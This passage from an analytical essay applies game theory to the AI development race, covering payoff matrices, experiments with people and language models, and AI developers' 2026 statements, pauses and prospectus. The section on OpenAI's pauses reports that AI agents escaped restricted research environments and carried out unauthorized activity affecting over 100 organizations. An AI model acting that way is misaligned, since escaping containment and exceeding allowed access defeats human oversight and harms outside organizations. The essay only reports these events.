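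Whether a race for a single decisive prize is a one-shot game therefore depends on how likely someone is to win the prize before the others can react. The table extends the example to cheating that rivals do not notice immediately.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Longest that cheating can go unnoticed before the threat fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13 rounds |
| 10% | 6 rounds |
| 30% | 1 round |
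| 60% | The threat fails even if rivals notice at once |

If a round lasts a month, inspectors have half a year to discover a secret programme when the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a month, but one month when it is 30 per cent. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment can work only if countries can detect cheating, and that verification matters even more in a repeated game.

Two of the model's assumptions may make restraint look easier than it is. The first is that the chance of AGI stays the same in every round, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If both countries knew that it would rise above one half on a particular date and stay there, both would accelerate from that date and, by backward induction, in every earlier round too. The second assumption is that cheating brings no lasting lead, since each country again has an even chance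 of being first once the rival also accelerates. If a year of secret work left the cheating country permanently ahead, it would lose less by being discovered. The threat of retaliation would then be weaker, for the same reason that it is weak against an attacker who can finish off his neighbour.

Income earned before AGI arrives can also work against restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that if AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, cooperation can last as long as mutual restraint pays better in the meantime than mutual acceleration. But faster progress might bring both countries more income. At a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, they can expect nine rounds before it arrives. If mutual acceleration earned each country 0.1 more per round, each would give up 0.9 through restraint, almost as much as the shared cost of 1 that restraint avoids. In that case, if accelerating alone paid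 at least as well as accelerating together, the threat of mutual acceleration would no longer deter either country.

### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paid to play a repeated race in pairs, and 340 completed it. Each pair played rival companies, and each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

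The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of its choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A company that lost the race faced no such risk.

Participants also earned points in each round, with payoffs that made the round a deadlock. A company got 2.4 for being Unsafe alone (T), 2 if both were Unsafe (P), 1 if both were Safe (R) and 0.6 for being Safe alone (S).

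The prize and the risk of a setback make the whole race a different game. Two companies that always choose Safe each expect 59 points, made up of half the prize (50) and 1 point from each of nine rounds. Two that always choose Unsafe each expect 68 points (50 + 18) multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Both companies therefore do better by always choosing Safe if the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. The table gives the expected totals for companies that make the same choice throughout.

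| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

By this measure, none of the three groups played a prisoner's dilemma, which would have required a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent.

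Participants could also change their choice from round to round, so they could gain a lot by cheating a little. One Unsafe choice puts a company half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a company that chooses Unsafe once expects about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, because a single Unsafe choice creates only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the groups once companies can respond to each other's moves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, small lapses in safety against a careful rival were also advantageous, but large ones were not.

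From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that willingness to gamble would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others was statistically significant, but the researchers added the 10 per cent group only after seeing how the first participants behaved.

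These figures show that players' choices can reveal little about their payoffs. An observer who saw only the share of Unsafe choices could not have distinguished the 60 per cent group from the 90 per cent group, even though mutual Unsafe play was worth four times as much in one group as in the other.

The rival's last move seemed to matter more than the risk. Among participants who had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who saw Unsafe as the best choice whatever the rival did would have had no reason to respond this way. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual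 standard for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players chose Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

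### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and an average of 56 per cent for the human participants. Pham and colleagues also grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, but the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two.

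The models all played with the same rules and payoffs, so the payoffs cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Some of the choices may not have been responses to the payoffs. Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time when the prompt set the same rules in a different story.

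GPT-5-nano was just as sensitive to its instructions. When it was in the lead in races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6 per cent of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63 per cent if the prompt described one who liked risk. Pham and colleagues caution that "Safe" and "Unsafe" are names for moves in this game and do not measure how safe a model is in general.

Experiments like these can show how people or language models behave under given payoffs, such as whether players copy a rival's recklessness or become more careful when their personal risk is higher. But the experimenters chose the size of the prize, the risk of a setback and who would suffer from it, so the results cannot show what payoffs AI developers face. In the experimental race, a setback harms only the winner, whereas a loss of control over AGI could harm every developer and everyone else.

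Small changes to these choices can produce a different game. At a maximum risk of 30 per cent, companies that make the same choice throughout are in a prisoner's dilemma if the prize is 100 points. If the prize is 10 points, they are in a deadlock (T is 22.1, P is 16.1, R is 14 and S is 5.4), and both would score lower by agreeing to be safe.

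## What developers' words and conduct show about their preferences

Evidence about AI developers' payoffs has to come from the developers themselves. They are plainly racing, but that fits a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock and the bad equilibrium of an assurance game equally well, as does an attack by both of Hobbes's neighbours. Telling these games apart requires knowing what a developer would do in other circumstances.

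| What a developer does | What this suggests | Games that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, assurance game |
| Pauses alone, at real cost, while its rivals race | S > P | Chicken, harmony |
| Refuses a pause that would bind everyone | P > R | Deadlock |
| Accepts a pause that binds everyone, but will not pause alone | R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game |
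| Holds back when its rivals do, although nothing forces it to | R > T | Assurance game, harmony |

A developer that held back voluntarily would show that it was not in a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can observe this choice until its rivals have held back.

Conduct is usually better evidence than words because it requires a greater sacrifice, but a company might pause training for many reasons, such as to repair a security hole or because it fears lawsuits or new laws. Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so a pause for any of these reasons would still show that S was above P at the time. It would not show that the company would pause again after repairing the hole, or that it would pause for long enough to lose its position.

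### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). The company would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Taken at face value, this means Anthropic prefers a joint pause (R) to a race (P), and a race to pausing alone (S). It doesn't show whether Anthropic would rather race while others pause (T) than join them, because a company tempted to cheat would also want an agreement that kept its rivals from cheating.

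Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that the call was genuine and thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse. Even a company in deadlock might make such an offer. Suppose a mutual pause would leave the company worse off by 100, but offering one improves its reputation by 1. It should make the offer if it thinks the chance that everyone will accept is below 1 per cent.

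In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Someone can want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet, so the signatories need only think that R might exceed P one day. The signatures also show what employees want, and most employees do not decide how fast their company develops AI.

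Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Infobae points out in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that this let others check what Anthropic was doing but did not slow it down.

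Amodei thought that a coordinated slowdown might give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) without costing developers their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. His argument supports ranking this kind of mutual restraint above mutual racing (R > P), and his decision not to slow down alone fits ranking mutual racing above unilateral restraint (P > S).

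Anthropic's decision to invite outside evaluators may also be evidence about whether T > R. A company that planned to break an agreement in secret would not want outsiders in its offices. Anthropic invited them before any rival had agreed to do the same, which is some reason to think it would keep an agreement. But a company tempted to cheat might still accept inspection to get its rivals inspected, and Anthropic did ask governments to impose the same requirement on other developers. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

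Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, but said this did not mean stopping. In a statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he accepted that precautions would slow OpenAI down and said that no competitive pressure justified recklessness. He also saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. One precaution was to write a "safety case" before any large training run that OpenAI expected to make a model much more capable. If Altman meant that OpenAI would take such precautions whatever its rivals did, he was denying P > S, at least for precautions of this size.

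Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. A company that did this would withhold those capabilities from its customers while still racing its rivals in research.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after these statements, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This does not prove that they were insincere, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game could want everyone to slow down and still race until the others did.

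### Pauses that companies made alone

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, after its AI agents escaped from restricted research environments. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up.

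OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). It later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). If so, OpenAI preferred pausing alone to continuing to train, which puts S above P for those 11 days.

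But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause that had little to do with the race. During the pause, its own test agents found several ways out of its systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. The pause also lasted less than a quarter of the time that a typical leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index.

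Rivals have so far shown little sign of gaining from OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought it had struggled relative to OpenAI. Customers buy finished models, though, so a pause in training may take months to affect OpenAI.

Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause alone if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed this change among his complaints, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company with a long lead can pause and still be ahead, like the front-runner in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The policy therefore suggests that Anthropic ranks P above S in a close race but might not if it were far ahead.

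Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining for its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

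This is better evidence against P > S than OpenAI's pauses, since Anthropic was not responding to an emergency. But Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check when training begins. Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing one on 22 September and two on 9 November. Part of the delay was meant to make the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) harder to steal, which would protect Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public. Anthropic may also have been far enough ahead to delay without falling behind. Mowshowitz thought in the autumn that it clearly had the best model on offer.

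Even with the delay, Anthropic may also be moving faster than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a half-year, Anthropic would still advance about one and a half times as fast as before. Progress did not stop entirely, because its smaller research projects continued.

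Amodei pointed to a longer sacrifice in October. He wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal through this and other decisions on Amodei's list, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Holding back a release is also different from halting research, because a company can keep using a model it does not sell.

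Anthropic has also begun a trial in which, when a new model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer at the frontier to wait about 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is a trial, so Anthropic might accept a longer one alone. But the difference between the two waits fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team does best to be more careful when its rival is. A developer whose rivals race might then prefer to race too (P > S) if the alternative were waiting three months, but not if it were waiting two weeks.

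None of these pauses tested T > R. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but OpenAI had resumed training by then, so Google's rivals had not all stopped. OpenAI's September pause ended about a month before Anthropic's delayed run had been due to start. If the pause and the delay had overlapped, a third company's reaction would have been better evidence of how it ranked T and R.

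### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. Tech Trenches is sceptical of Anthropic's public statements but gives the prospectus more weight, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". As Mowshowitz reads it, the company also said that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, and that, apart from the evaluators, it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

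Anthropic's prospectus lists restraint as a risk to its business. This supports P > S on ordinary commercial grounds, without any appeal to China or the safety benefits of being in front. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, so they have a reason to include unlikely ones, and Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages. The list shows that Anthropic thought restraint could be costly, but not how it weighed that cost against a catastrophe.

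The prospectus also suggests a selfish reason for wanting rivals to be careful. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If mutual racing makes such incidents more likely, it lowers P for every developer, even one that cares only about money. The same fear could explain why a company would want to be seen taking precautions.

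Anthropic's spending commitments, however, count against R > P. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and reported that most of them can't be canceled. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its third-quarter level of about $67 billion a year, these payments would take between two thirds and nearly all of it.

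Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk that it would default on its payments, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A long mutual pause could therefore hurt the company even if no rival gained from it. Continued growth in sales of its existing models would reduce that danger and use some of its computing capacity. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to cover two or three years of those payments.

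### Whether anyone wants mutual restraint

The third condition, R > P, receives less attention than the other two because it seems obvious that everyone would be safer if everyone slowed down. But a developer may want slower development without wanting it to stop altogether.

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should slow down, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that it could be built safely. The first argument is only a reason not to pause alone, but the other two would still apply if everyone paused.

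Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would show which game he thinks he is in. If he would welcome such a pause, R exceeds P and the obstacle is getting others to join. If he would refuse, the choice between building AI and stopping is a deadlock for him, even though the choice between fast and slow development is not. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, so his ranking depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is.

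OpenAI's position is similarly mixed. In a November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). These statements are consistent if Altman and Brockman think OpenAI can continue without giving up human control. Like almost anyone, they prefer a world without superintelligence to a catastrophe, but that is different from preferring mutual restraint to a race that might turn out well.

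The two companies also disagree about who should impose restraint. OpenAI proposed limits that developers would agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that ignored the limits. Such an agreement could work among developers who rank R above T and mainly need to know what the others are doing. Amodei wants the law to let officials block training or release, because he does not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. He seems to expect at least some developers to cheat on a voluntary agreement.

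Governments have shown less interest in slowing down. Donald Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If he would refuse even a slowdown that bound China, his preferences are those of deadlock. But his remark was about the value of winning. That could lead him to reject restraint by America alone, but it doesn't show how he ranks restraint by both countries. His government has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline might make racing safer without slowing it, so this doesn't show whether he would accept a joint slowdown either.

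The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. For China, a deal on those terms might mean slowing down while behind, with no chance to catch up, which is worse than the mutual restraint in a symmetrical matrix. China could reject such an offer and still prefer a more equal one to a race.

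Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day that Amodei published his November essay. However, MSCI was adding the shares to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. The essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies then fell. Investors were also reacting to one company's short delay, so the rise is weak evidence of how they would value a long slowdown across the industry.

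### Whether a slowdown would be a cartel

Some critics think the leading companies want mutual restraint for the wrong reason. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at developers who can afford large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

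Altman has raised a similar concern. According to Inc. Russia, he said in the summer that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down without letting the largest developers close the market through regulation, and without appearing to collude. The leading companies do have a business model to protect. Dean Ball, who leads strategic forecasting at OpenAI, thought that open-weight models such as China's Kimi K3 could undermine it, according to the same report.

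If Le Pogam is right, R still exceeds P for the leading companies, because they would make more money under the rules than in a race. But profit would then be their reason for preferring the rules, which would make their preference a poor guide to what anyone else should want. It would also be more likely that T exceeds R, because members of a cartel have a reason to cheat, whereas a company that fears a catastrophe may not.

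One answer to the objection is that Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A compulsory wait would slow the leaders and give smaller rivals time to catch up. Suppose a follower is 180 days behind and otherwise works at the same speed. If only the leader has to wait 75 days after each new model, the follower will catch up within three generations. The same rules would then apply to the follower too, and a small company would find the cost of tests and audits harder to bear.

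Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules, and to let states pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to ask for either. But before the November essay, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, which is one of Calvin's complaints. Anthropic's lobbying therefore gives some support to both sides.

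A private agreement would be more open to Le Pogam's charge than a law, since the companies would set the limits themselves. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, and Infobae reports that he wants the US government to exempt rivals from competition law so that they can discuss them. Government supervision would make it harder for the companies to use such talks to divide the market, but it would not address Le Pogam's worry that the supervisors might abuse their power.

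### Who decides for a company

A matrix treats each company as one player with one ranking of outcomes, but people in the same company can disagree. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay and said that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae notes that Amodei agreed with much of Coxon's diagnosis but would not commit the company to slowing down alone. Calvin contrasted Anthropic's talk of safety with its spending on computing power and its use of Claude to speed up AI research.

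These differences make a company's conduct harder to interpret. A delay might show that its leaders have come to prefer restraint, or only that its security staff prevailed in one internal dispute. Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Engineers who usually built products worked on security instead, and the company's behaviour changed even though its commercial interests were much the same.

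Anthropic's reasons for staying in front also depend on who is speaking. Calvin's list includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place", which would make losing the lead bad even for someone who cared only about safety. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei wrote that a company that wasn't in the lead could still encourage others to be careful, though less effectively. On Amodei's view, S is higher than the comment implies, so the case for P > S has to rely more on money, or on how careless the new leader would be.

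According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, a single share held for Anthropic's founders as a group carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust will elect a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Ordinary shareholders who opposed a pause could sell their shares or complain, but they could not outvote the founders. So when Anthropic's leaders say that competition forces them to keep going, they are describing how they themselves weigh the loss of customers, staff and influence against the danger of continuing.
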